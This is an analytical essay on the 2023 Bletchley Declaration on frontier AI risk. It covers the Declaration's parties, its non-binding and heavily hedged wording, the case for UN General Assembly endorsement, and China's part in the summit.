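# The Bletchley Declaration as a basis for universal agreement on frontier AI risk

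## The Bletchley Declaration and the case for taking it to the United Nations

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement by governments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it on 1 November 2023 at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

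*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) deals largely with frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrow systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The parties see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, either through deliberate misuse or through "issues of control". That phrase covers loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot correct. The parties' agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and write policies to match in each country.

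Whether the Declaration would be a good basis for agreement among all 193 members of the United Nations is a separate question, and there is an alternative. Two days before the summit, the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the Hiroshima texts, a set of Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

### Why Britain called the summit, and who came

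During a visit to Washington in June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked President Biden to back the summit (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reports that some critics saw the summit as one more process in a crowded field, and that Britain was looking to establish itself as a leader in AI.

Sunak gave the official reason in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit: "Right now, we don't have a shared understanding of the risks that we ..." He promised to push for the first international statement on the nature of those risks. He also declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This partly explains why the Declaration has much more about studying risks than about rules.

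A month earlier, Dowden (2023) had described the plan for the summit to the General Assembly, the UN body in which every member has one vote. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, he said that the main dangers of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He wanted the summit to reach a common understanding of the most extreme risks, and he called for "a new form of multilateralism" because technology companies often have as much influence as a country. He did not ask the Assembly to take up the summit's results.

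About 150 people attended the summit. The UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* described them beforehand as a "small, but focused group". Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees: 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil-society organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations, including the UN. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent.

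Most governments sent deputies or technology ministers. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and neither Biden nor President Macron of France attended, as LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* (2023) reported on the opening day. China, which Sunak had invited despite objections to its attendance, sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported shortly afterwards that Wu had also sat in the closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day, which nobody had publicly acknowledged at the time.

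The governments had evidently settled the wording before the talks began, so the roundtables at Bletchley Park can have had little effect on it. Britain announced the agreement on the first day, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented it as a first step "as we begin 2 days" of discussion. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) separately sets out what the roundtables produced. On 2 November the countries agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller number of them agreed with AI companies that states should test new models before release. Participants also suggested stronger measures, such as turning voluntary commitments into law or presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, but left these to later summits. None of this is in the Declaration,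 so a UN member that endorsed the Declaration would not be committing to the testing plan.

### The parties, and how to count them

The Declaration ends with an alphabetical list of parties. Sorted by region, it looks like this:

| Region | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 9 |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore; New Zealand since 2024 | 8, now 9 |
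| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States | 4 |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 |
| Total | The European Union is a party in addition | 28, now 29 |

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Declaration, but many accounts count the EU as one of the 28. The mistake probably started with the British announcement. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) opens with "28 countries convened by the UK and including the US, EU and China", then two paragraphs later gives the correct figure of 28 countries "as well as the EU". The first version spread to other accounts, including PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. The Australian government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*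 correctly places Australia "alongside the EU and 27 countries", and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reaches the same total by naming the United States, China, the UK and the EU and adding twenty-five other countries. A closing note in the Declaration may have added to the confusion by providing that "countries" can include international organisations, but on that usage the total would be 29.

The British government's list of confirmed attendees, last updated on 31 October 2023, includes New Zealand but not Chile, while the Declaration published the next day includes Chile but not New Zealand. Neither document gives a reason, so an invitation to Bletchley Park does not prove that a country agreed to the text.

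The UK government claimed in a statement to the House of Lords that the parties accounted for a majority of the world's population and economy (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). This is plausible, since China and India alone hold more than a third of the world's people. In the General Assembly, however, Rwanda's vote counts as much as China's, so what matters is the number of governments. With New Zealand, the parties make up only 15 per cent of the UN's membership. The other 164 members have not endorsed the text in their own name, though 21 of them belong to the EU, which has. Russia is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has not endorsed it, and nearly all African countries are also missing.

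### A political declaration without signatures

The Declaration is a political declaration, a statement of governments' shared views and intentions that creates no legal obligation. In it, governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "resolve". They set no date for entry into force and no process of ratification, and they created no body to check what anyone does afterwards. Baines, in *The AI Safety Summit*, a commentary for the British Foreign Policy Group written within days of the event, called it "not legally binding" and thought it gave little detail on how to make frontier AI safe.

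Nor does the document carry signatures. The list of parties stands under the words "The countries represented were". In the version of 1 November 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), there was also a one-word heading above it, "Agreement", which the British government's current page lacks. Yet nearly everyone writes that the countries "signed". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told the closing press audience that every nation represented had signed what he called the "Bletchley Park Communique", and ministers in London and Canberra used the same verb. It is harmless shorthand so long as nobody infers a treaty from it. (A signature would have changed little anyway. Governments sign plenty of non-binding documents, and what makes a treaty is the intention to create obligations.)

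Because the Declaration has no formal treaty procedures, a government can join by announcing that it is doing so, as the New Zealand government did in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, and can gradually stop taking part without telling anyone.

### Why take a small group's text to all 193 members

The Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima texts are club texts, meaning documents negotiated by a limited group of governments and not open to all states during drafting. Universal endorsement means formal approval by the UN membership as a whole, normally through a General Assembly resolution. This differs from adding parties one at a time, as happened with New Zealand, because the Assembly would pass a resolution that welcomes or endorses the text, possibly without a vote. It handles other business this way. The United Nations' *UN General Assembly endorses the UN80 Initiative* describes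 a resolution, introduced by Russia and adopted without a vote, that "welcomes" the Secretary-General's efforts to reform the organisation.

The main reason for taking the Bletchley Declaration to the United Nations is that frontier AI could harm everyone, while only a few rich countries and laboratories had the computing power and knowledge to develop it, as Chatham House observed in 2023. Participation in rule-making has been similarly uneven. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that the G7 countries were party to all seven and 118 states were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group and none of the 29 in the Western group.

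The Advisory Body regards this as both unfair and ineffective. Its members argue that rules must be global to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and to catch incidents that cross jurisdictions, and that no group of states will be able to control the technology alone as it spreads. UNRIC's *Secretary-General: AI governance must be in line with UN Charter* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar case at the summit, where he called the UN "an inclusive, equitable and universal platform" for coordinating AI governance. The Declaration provides some basis for this argument, because its parties resolved to "broaden" their cooperation on frontier risks "with further countries".

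But some people defend agreement among a smaller group of countries. Chatham House pointed out that every system of governance trades inclusiveness against speed, and it described one model in which a small group adopts minimum standards and then restricts AI trade with countries outside the group. If a handful of states host nearly all the frontier developers, agreement among them might provide most of the safety, and approval by another 164 governments would add legitimacy more than protection. The case for universal agreement must then be that more states will host frontier developers, or that states without laboratories will matter in some other way, for example as places where misuse occurs.

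The argument from fairness also doesn't fit well with asking the General Assembly to approve the Declaration. The Advisory Body wants excluded countries to take part in deciding, but these countries would be voting on a finished text they didn't help write. The Assembly could reopen the wording, but the countries that agreed to the Declaration in 2023 might then no longer support it, and their agreement is the text's main appeal.

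### The case in seven premises

Searches of the web and of academic preprints found no proposal that the General Assembly endorse the Bletchley Declaration itself, so the case for it has to draw on arguments made for other purposes. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards, all under the UN, but did not single out any existing text for adoption. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* looks to the summits for progress and says their success depends on keeping to AI safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, also treats Bletchley as the start of a gradual building of consensus. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes well beyond endorsement and proposes a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly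 and, in time, binding conventions.

Together, these arguments make a case with seven premises, and all but one must hold for the proposal to be worth a government's effort. The exception is the comparison with the G7's Hiroshima texts. If that failed, the Declaration might still deserve approval, but not in preference to those texts.

1. The text contains something worth endorsing. Its drafters used many hedges, meaning wording such as "as appropriate" or "national circumstances" that leaves a state free to decide whether and how to act. Enough substance has to survive the hedging for approval to mean anything.
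2. China's agreement is real and carries over to the UN. A vice-minister's assent at a British summit is weaker evidence than a vote in New York. In its favour, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, record that China and the United States have since jointly backed UN resolutions on AI.
3. The Hiroshima texts are less acceptable to the wider membership. The G7 wrote them without China, which may count against them. A text can also be easy to accept because it demands little, so acceptability alone does not make the Declaration the better choice.
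4. A workable procedure exists. Some government would have to sponsor a resolution, and the sponsors would have to decide whether to offer the text as it stands or let other members amend it.
5. Endorsement would add to what the UN has already said. The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one on safe, secure and trustworthy systems for sustainable development and one on capacity-building. The Declaration would have to supply something that these lack.
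6. The main parties still stand by the text. Sunak and Biden have both left office, and a political declaration is worth only as much as the current governments' willingness to act on it.
7. No newer text serves better. In July 2026 all 193 members met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The UN's new scientific panel has meanwhile counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports. Anyone who brings the Declaration to the Assembly now has to explain why members should go back to wording from 2023.

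## What the text asks of states, and how vague it is

Most sentences in the Bletchley Declaration record what governments think about AI, and only a few record what they intend to do. The quickest way to tell them apart is by the main verb. This table counts the main verbs that the parties use of themselves ("we affirm", "we note") in the text the UK government published:

| Verb | Times used | What it introduces |
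|---|---|---|
| Affirm (once "reaffirm") | 6 | Views, such as that AI should be safe or that understanding its risks is urgent |
| Welcome | 3 | Approval of existing international efforts, and of policies that help developing countries |
| Recognise | 2 | Views, such as that countries should consider the importance of proportionate regulation |
| Note | 2 | Lesser points, such as the risk from deceptive content |
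| Encourage | 1 | A request to developers and others for transparency |
| Resolve | 4 | Things the governments intend to do |

A government that affirms the need for safe AI has stated an opinion and promised nothing about its own conduct. "Encourage" asks something of other people. Only "resolve" commits the governments themselves, and they use it for four intentions:

- to work together so that AI is safe, trustworthy and responsible
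- to intensify and sustain their cooperation on frontier risks, and to bring in more countries
- to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety
- to sustain a global dialogue on AI and continue research on frontier safety

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, one of the harshest reviews, counted only the general resolution to work together as a "commitment". That overlooks the other three, but they are not much firmer. None of the four comes with a deadline or a budget. All of them also mention "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", so a government can keep its word in whichever forum it prefers. (The UN is one of those fora, which is convenient for anyone who wants to take the text to New York.)

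The Bletchley Declaration says the parties' agenda on frontier risk "will focus on" building a shared scientific understanding and on risk-based policies in each country. It is hard to tell whether this is a commitment, because "will" sounds like a promise, but a government can keep a subject on its agenda for years without deciding anything.

All of this is typical of a document of its kind. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, collected more than 3,000 non-binding agreements that the United States had made with other governments. Some look like treaties, with numbered articles and rules for termination. Others are joint statements issued after a meeting, which often read more like press releases. The Declaration clearly belongs to the second group. Bradley and colleagues observe that the commitments in joint statements tend to be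 too general to raise questions of compliance.

### What counts as frontier AI

The Declaration is most specific about frontier AI, but its definition contains no number. A general-purpose model belongs to the frontier if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of "today's most advanced models", so which models qualify depends on what "today" means. If it means 1 November 2023, the class keeps growing, because ordinary models eventually catch up with the best ones of that year. If it means the day someone reads the text, a model drops out once better ones overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

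The difference is already large. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) mentions that by November 2026 advances in frontier models had led to a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. It also describes the frontier as "a moving capability boundary", which is probably how most people read the definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the term by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or training.

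The definition also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, but it's unclear which capabilities to compare. A program that designs proteins can't write an essay, but it may be better at its one task than any general-purpose model. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't specify which narrow systems are relevant or who decides.

A moving definition has the advantage that nobody has to rewrite it when new models appear. *Convergent Flexibility* (2021), a study of how international law keeps up with technology, argues that efforts to remove ambiguity can make law harder to apply to new inventions. The EU, for example, initially set a precise threshold, singling out models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the EU proposed it. As algorithms improve,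 developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so a dangerous model could later fall below the threshold.

The Declaration's definition is too imprecise to enforce. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which defines frontier models by the danger they may pose to public safety, concluded that binding regulation would need a much more precise definition and that its authors were not yet confident of any particular wording. A political declaration needs less precision. Governments can agree that frontier AI needs study while disagreeing about whether a given model counts as frontier AI, and the disagreement becomes serious only when they impose a duty that depends on the term.

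### The risks, and who is responsible for them

The parties are "especially concerned" about frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about its potential to amplify other risks such as disinformation. They don't mention military uses. They attribute the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want.

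The wording here is cautious. Risks "may arise" and there is "potential for" serious or even catastrophic harm, with no indication of how likely such harm is. The word "extinction" does not appear, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement containing it in May 2023, organised by the Center for AI Safety.

The Declaration's most substantial passage commits 28 governments and the EU to the view that AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. They also agree that part of the reason is that people don't fully understand what frontier models can do and so have trouble predicting it. A government that thought loss of control was implausible would have had grounds to object to this passage.

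The parties then affirm that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through safety testing and evaluations. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed this and identified those responsible as mostly rich technology companies and the governments of the countries where they are based. The governments are his addition, since the Declaration places the responsibility on "actors developing frontier AI capabilities". The parties never commit to making companies meet it.

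The signatories encourage "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. A company could satisfy this by publishing a plan, regardless of its later test results. Six leading companies had published safety policies the week before the summit, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues found that these lacked key detail.

### Seven hedges

The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the Declaration, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" occurs twice. That makes seven hedges, each of which releases a state from something:

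| Hedge | What it qualifies | What a state remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| "where appropriate" | Classifying AI by level of risk | Have no classification |
| "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | The basis for such a classification | Use its own criteria |
| "where appropriate" | Cooperating on common principles and codes of conduct | Stay out of any code |
| "as appropriate" | Acting on frontier risks | Study a risk and then do nothing |
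| "as appropriate" | Involving a broad range of partners | Choose whom to work with |
| "as appropriate" | Collaborating on safety policies | Make policy alone |
| "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | Differences between countries' policies | Have weaker rules than its neighbours |

A looser count of vague phrases would be higher. Countries "should consider the importance of" a proportionate approach to regulation, so they need only think about it. Developers also have some leeway, because the transparency they should provide is "context-appropriate" and they may ensure safety by "other appropriate measures" than testing.

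The position of the hedges matters more than their number. Only one is in a "resolve" clause, where the parties undertake to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. This commits them to identifying and understanding the risks but lets each decide for itself whether to act. The commitments to a research network and continuing dialogue have no such hedge. The governments were evidently willing to promise to study and talk, but kept their discretion over everything else.

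### Three test acts

Suppose a country endorses the Declaration, but its government then builds no capacity to test AI models, a developer releases a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, and the country stops attending the summits. Would any of these breach the text?

The Declaration comes closest to addressing testing capacity in its agenda, where the parties include "developing relevant public sector capability" among their national policies. They don't specify how much capability or by when, and they accept that approaches may differ with national circumstances. A country with no frontier developers could reasonably conclude that it needs no such capability, and many seem to have done so. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counted eight national AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that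 research and test advanced models, and considered only the British one well resourced. All eight are in countries that agreed to the Declaration, but by her count the other 21 parties had no such institute. Some of the 21 may test models in other ways, but any that don't are not in breach of the Declaration.

A developer that releases a model without testing it comes closer to a breach, because the parties name safety testing and evaluations as part of a developer's responsibility. Anyone could fairly say that the release was contrary to the Declaration. But the developer never agreed to the Declaration, and its home government only affirmed that the responsibility exists. The developer might also argue that it relied on "other appropriate measures", such as limiting who could use the model. Moreover, the responsibility applies "in particular" to systems that are "unusually powerful and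 potentially harmful", and a developer that has run no tests may not know whether its model is one of them.

Of the three acts, only leaving the summits involves a "resolve" clause. The parties resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks through various channels, "including future international AI Safety Summits". Because the summits are only an example of a channel, a government could skip all of them and point to its work at the UN or with a few allies. According to Rachovitsa, the United States did not take part in the second and third joint testing exercises of the international network of safety institutes. Nothing in the Declaration required it to. Only a state that ended all cooperation on frontier risk would clearly break its resolution.

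Attendance would prove little, because a government can attend every summit and rarely discuss frontier safety. Each host sets the agenda of its own summit, and the series still has only an ad hoc secretariat, as the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* observed in 2026.

The Declaration does not make clear what governments must do about testing, places only a moral responsibility on developers, and contains a real commitment on the summits that states can easily avoid. A UN member that endorsed it could therefore hold other members to very little. Nobody drafted the Declaration as a set of rules, but a member deciding whether to endorse it would want to know how little it binds the others.

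### Do such texts change anything?

Critics complained that the Declaration would change nothing and that governments would present it as an achievement anyway. The UK government, which chaired the summit, did call it a "landmark agreement". In a PoliticsHome commentary, a critic pointed out that Britain and the United States were meanwhile trying to weaken a binding AI convention at the Council of Europe, partly by excluding the private sector, and asked whether the summit was a distraction meant to produce "performative and non-binding policy".

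Britain's record also supports the critics, because endorsing the Declaration put neither party under any pressure to legislate. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Declaration by calling for binding requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. His party promised these in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, and Kyle became technology secretary. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the new government still did not fully commit to an AI bill in its first parliamentary session, possibly for fear of losing American investment.

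It is hard to tell whether the Declaration changed anything, because governments took other steps on AI safety in the same week. Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that required American developers of the most advanced models to report their safety testing. The United States and Britain announced their safety institutes on 1 and 2 November. The two governments must have been preparing these steps for some time, so the Declaration can't have caused them.

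The Declaration may have influenced later policy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) credits it with focusing attention on frontier risk. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that the summits have driven action by governments and companies. For example, companies promised in Seoul to present risk management frameworks at the following summit in Paris. But their evidence concerns the meetings, which they describe as "primarily discussion-based", so it's hard to tell what the Declaration's wording contributed. They also drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, who had reason to view those summits favourably.

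A strict treaty was not in practice an alternative to a vague declaration, though some critics write as if it were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the international instruments on AI and finds that only one is binding. The rest are soft law, meaning non-binding rules and declarations. The binding one is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that eight jurisdictions in its sample had negotiated or signed the convention, and that none of them gained an obligation directed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

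Raustiala, a legal scholar, distinguishes three features of an agreement that people tend to conflate: whether it is legally binding, how much change it requires, and whether anyone reviews compliance. The Declaration is weak on all three. Making it binding would fix only the first, and a binding promise to act "as appropriate" would be nearly as easy to keep as the current non-binding one.

### What hedging costs

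The effect of vague wording is difficult to measure because negotiators usually put it where governments are least willing to act. If a government then does nothing, the wording may not be the reason. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, largely avoid this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a set of standards for national human rights institutions. A handful of practitioners drafted the principles over a couple of days in 1991. The General Assembly adopted them in a non-binding resolution in 1993, and governments had almost no opportunity to weaken them. Some provisions use "shall" and others only "may".

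Linos and Pegram tracked 22 of these provisions in the human rights institutions of 107 countries. They reported in Good Authority, a political science website for the public, that a firm recommendation raised the probability that a country would adopt a provision from 55 to 74 per cent. A weak recommendation left the probability unchanged or reduced it. In Chile, a minister defended an institution that could not hear individual complaints by pointing out that the Principles did not require this power. Authoritarian governments in particular ignored the flexible provisions or did less about them than before.

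This supports taking a text to the General Assembly, since it shows that a non-binding resolution can change what states do, but it also points to a weakness in the Bletchley wording. The Declaration never uses "shall" and uses "must" only once, in the phrase "safety must be considered". If Linos and Pegram are right, writing that governments will "as appropriate act" may have no more effect than not mentioning action at all. The comparison has limits, because anyone can check whether an institution's charter includes a power, while "cooperation" is hard to verify however firmly it is worded. It still suggests that sponsors who reopened the wording for UN use should first revise the hedges on action.

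### The case for thin wording

Defenders reply that fewer parties would have agreed to firmer wording. Scholars disagree about why states use soft law, as Guzman and Meyer acknowledge in *International Soft Law*, but one plausible reason is that it takes less effort to agree on. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, notes that multilateral treaties typically take decades to agree and that non-binding texts are easier for states to decide on. The British government secured agreement on the declaration five months after announcing the summit.

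The separate Bletchley Park statement on testing models offers a rough comparison. It was more specific than the Declaration, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists only ten countries and the EU as supporters, without China. This fits the defenders' argument but doesn't prove it, because the hosts may never have offered China the statement.

In an article on the University of Southampton website, Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray gave a less flattering explanation for the broad agreement. They suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" may unite countries more easily than present problems such as election disinformation and copyright. If so, the governments agreed partly because they had not yet reached the questions that would divide them. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more hopeful and took the list of parties as a sign that there was more room for agreement than people often thought, but he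 too said the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, the journalist Meyer (2023) judged the declaration "a solid start" on the day it appeared, before anyone could know what it would lead to.

The other argument for the Declaration is that it gave rivals a shared vocabulary. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank wrote that China's participation "establishes a common language with which to discuss shared interests".

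There is some evidence for this among specialists. Velasco and colleagues define advanced AI as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities of the most powerful systems today", which is almost the Bletchley definition. Their 30 authors include scholars from Beijing and Shanghai as well as Oxford and Google DeepMind. The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit used a very similar definition, and those companies included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. But the common language is far from complete. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* still found no single agreed definition of frontier AI in 2026, and listed "hype" as one of the meanings in use.

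The vocabulary has been less durable among governments, and the countries that first promoted it have dropped it. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Rachovitsa reports that an American standards agency also told scientists working with the renamed institute to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. Both governments proposed renaming the international network of institutes too, but the network refused. The shared vocabulary is useful only while governments keep using it, and the Declaration gives them no reason to do so.

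Vague texts sometimes matter years later in ways their authors did not plan. US Justice Department officials told Bradley and colleagues that they treat non-binding agreements on competition law, often with China, India or Russia, as "trust-building exercises", and may move on to binding ones once they know their partners better. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China pledged to conduct their relations on broad principles such as respect for sovereignty, and this helped lead to normal diplomatic relations several years later. In both cases, though, the governments kept working on the relationship, and the text alone would have done little.

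The Helsinki Accords of 1975 were a non-binding agreement between the Western and Soviet blocs. Dissidents in the Soviet Union and its satellites rallied around promises that governments had not expected to constrain them much, and many people believe this helped to bring down the Soviet system. The BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* expects non-binding AI texts to have a milder effect, which is to influence later regulation. If the Declaration ever has an effect of this kind, it will most likely come from the clause on developers' "particularly strong responsibility", which a government without AI laboratories could quote to one that has them.

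## What China agreed to in 2023 and how far it carries

The Declaration's vague wording made it easy for rival governments to accept, so China's agreement may mean less than it seems. Anyone counting on Chinese support at the United Nations needs to know what China agreed to in 2023 and whether it still refers to the Declaration.

### The dispute over the invitation

Britain first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", which would have left China out. The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) reported public calls to include it by July 2023. In September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. According to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, he argued that the government could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations".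 Dowden told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" what part China would play.

The timing was awkward because a row had just broken out over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. Some Conservative backbenchers wanted Sunak to formally classify China as a threat. The state newspaper China Daily (2023) mocked Britain's "flip-flopping" over the invitation, which it blamed on domestic pressure and American influence.

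Japan was among the critics of inviting China, according to Huw Roberts in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of expert comments from the British defence think tank RUSI. These critics thought it was too early to involve China and wanted to build agreement among like-minded countries first. In Britain, the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith said the government's stance "smells of appeasement", according to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023). Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation and, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

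Truss also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Horsfall, who supported the invitation, allowed in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Truss might be right about compliance. This would be a serious objection to a treaty, but it matters less for a text that is so hard to breach.

Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Roberts also argued for including China, because if other governments agreed on measures to stop advanced models from giving out information useful for making biological weapons, people could still get it from a Chinese model. Roberts added that like-minded countries could already meet without China in forums such as the G7. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who usually favoured a harder line on Beijing, also welcomed the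 invitation, although he saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing".

On 26 October, six days before the summit opened, Sunak still could not say with complete certainty that the Chinese would come.

### Wu's speech and the Chinese coverage

Wu Zhaohui, China's lead delegate, had taken an interest in AI before the summit. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023) summarises a speech he gave in Beijing that June, in which he suggested that ChatGPT would start a new industrial revolution. At Bletchley Park he spoke in the opening session alongside Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary.

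Wu told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation quoted by Reuters. He called for countries to share knowledge about AI and make the technology available to the public, and offered to help build an international mechanism for governing it "with global participation". RTHK instead headlined its 2023 report *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit*.

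Much of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier, on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* uses nearly the same wording as Wu on equal rights, mutual respect and sharing knowledge. Wu was presenting China's alternative at a British summit on the day Britain announced its Declaration.

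In an interview for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, interpreted some of the speech as also aimed at the United States. He took the remark about equal rights as an allusion to American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened on 17 October. He also pointed out that Wu had defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China, at a time when some in the West were turning against it.

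The Chinese news agency Xinhua covered the speech in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) without mentioning the Declaration. The article describes the summit as "an important platform for dialogue" and reports that the delegation promoted the Initiative there. Ten days after the summit began, China's ambassador to Britain, Zheng Zeguang, published *We will work with global community on AI* (2023) in The Times. He described the gathering at Bletchley Park and went through the Initiative's proposals one by one, but did not name the Declaration.

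Other state media covered the Declaration more favorably. CGTN (2023), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that China had agreed to work with the United States, the EU and others to control the risks of AI. In Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), Chinese legal scholar Li Zonghui predicted that people would think of the Declaration first when they looked back for the origin of AI governance. The newspaper also wrote that the text "posits" a catastrophic risk to humanity, which is stronger than the Declaration's own wording. But another Chinese expert in the same article accused Western countries of forming a "small circle" against China.

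CGTN, Global Times and China Daily publish in English largely for foreigners, so their coverage is better evidence of how China wanted to appear abroad than of what officials told each other. Judging by that coverage, Beijing was glad for the world to know it had signed the declaration, but its diplomats preferred to talk about China's own text.

### The testing statement of the second day

China was not among the participants in the statement on safety testing that the UK government published on 2 November. The participants were the G7 members, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. The governments recognised their growing role in making sure that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models. They planned to invest in public testing capacity and, where safe, to share results with countries where a model would be deployed. All ten companies named in the statement were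 American or European.

It is not clear whether China refused this statement or never had the chance to join it. Dowden had said beforehand that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions for like-minded countries. Wu sat in on the second day, although Reuters reported at the time that the Chinese had not been included. He was missing from the official group photograph (The Japan Times, 2023). Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that the Chinese science ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. The story also mentions diplomatic protocol as a possible reason for Britain's silence about Wu, who was junior to the others in the room.

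China's absence from the list doesn't by itself show that it objected to the statement, since 17 other parties to the Declaration were also missing, including India and Brazil. Testing itself was not an obvious obstacle, because China had just called in its Initiative for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The difficulty was more likely who would do the testing. Under the statement, governments would work with others that have "aligned interests", and many of the tests would concern national security, where China could hardly have expected the United States to treat it as a partner.

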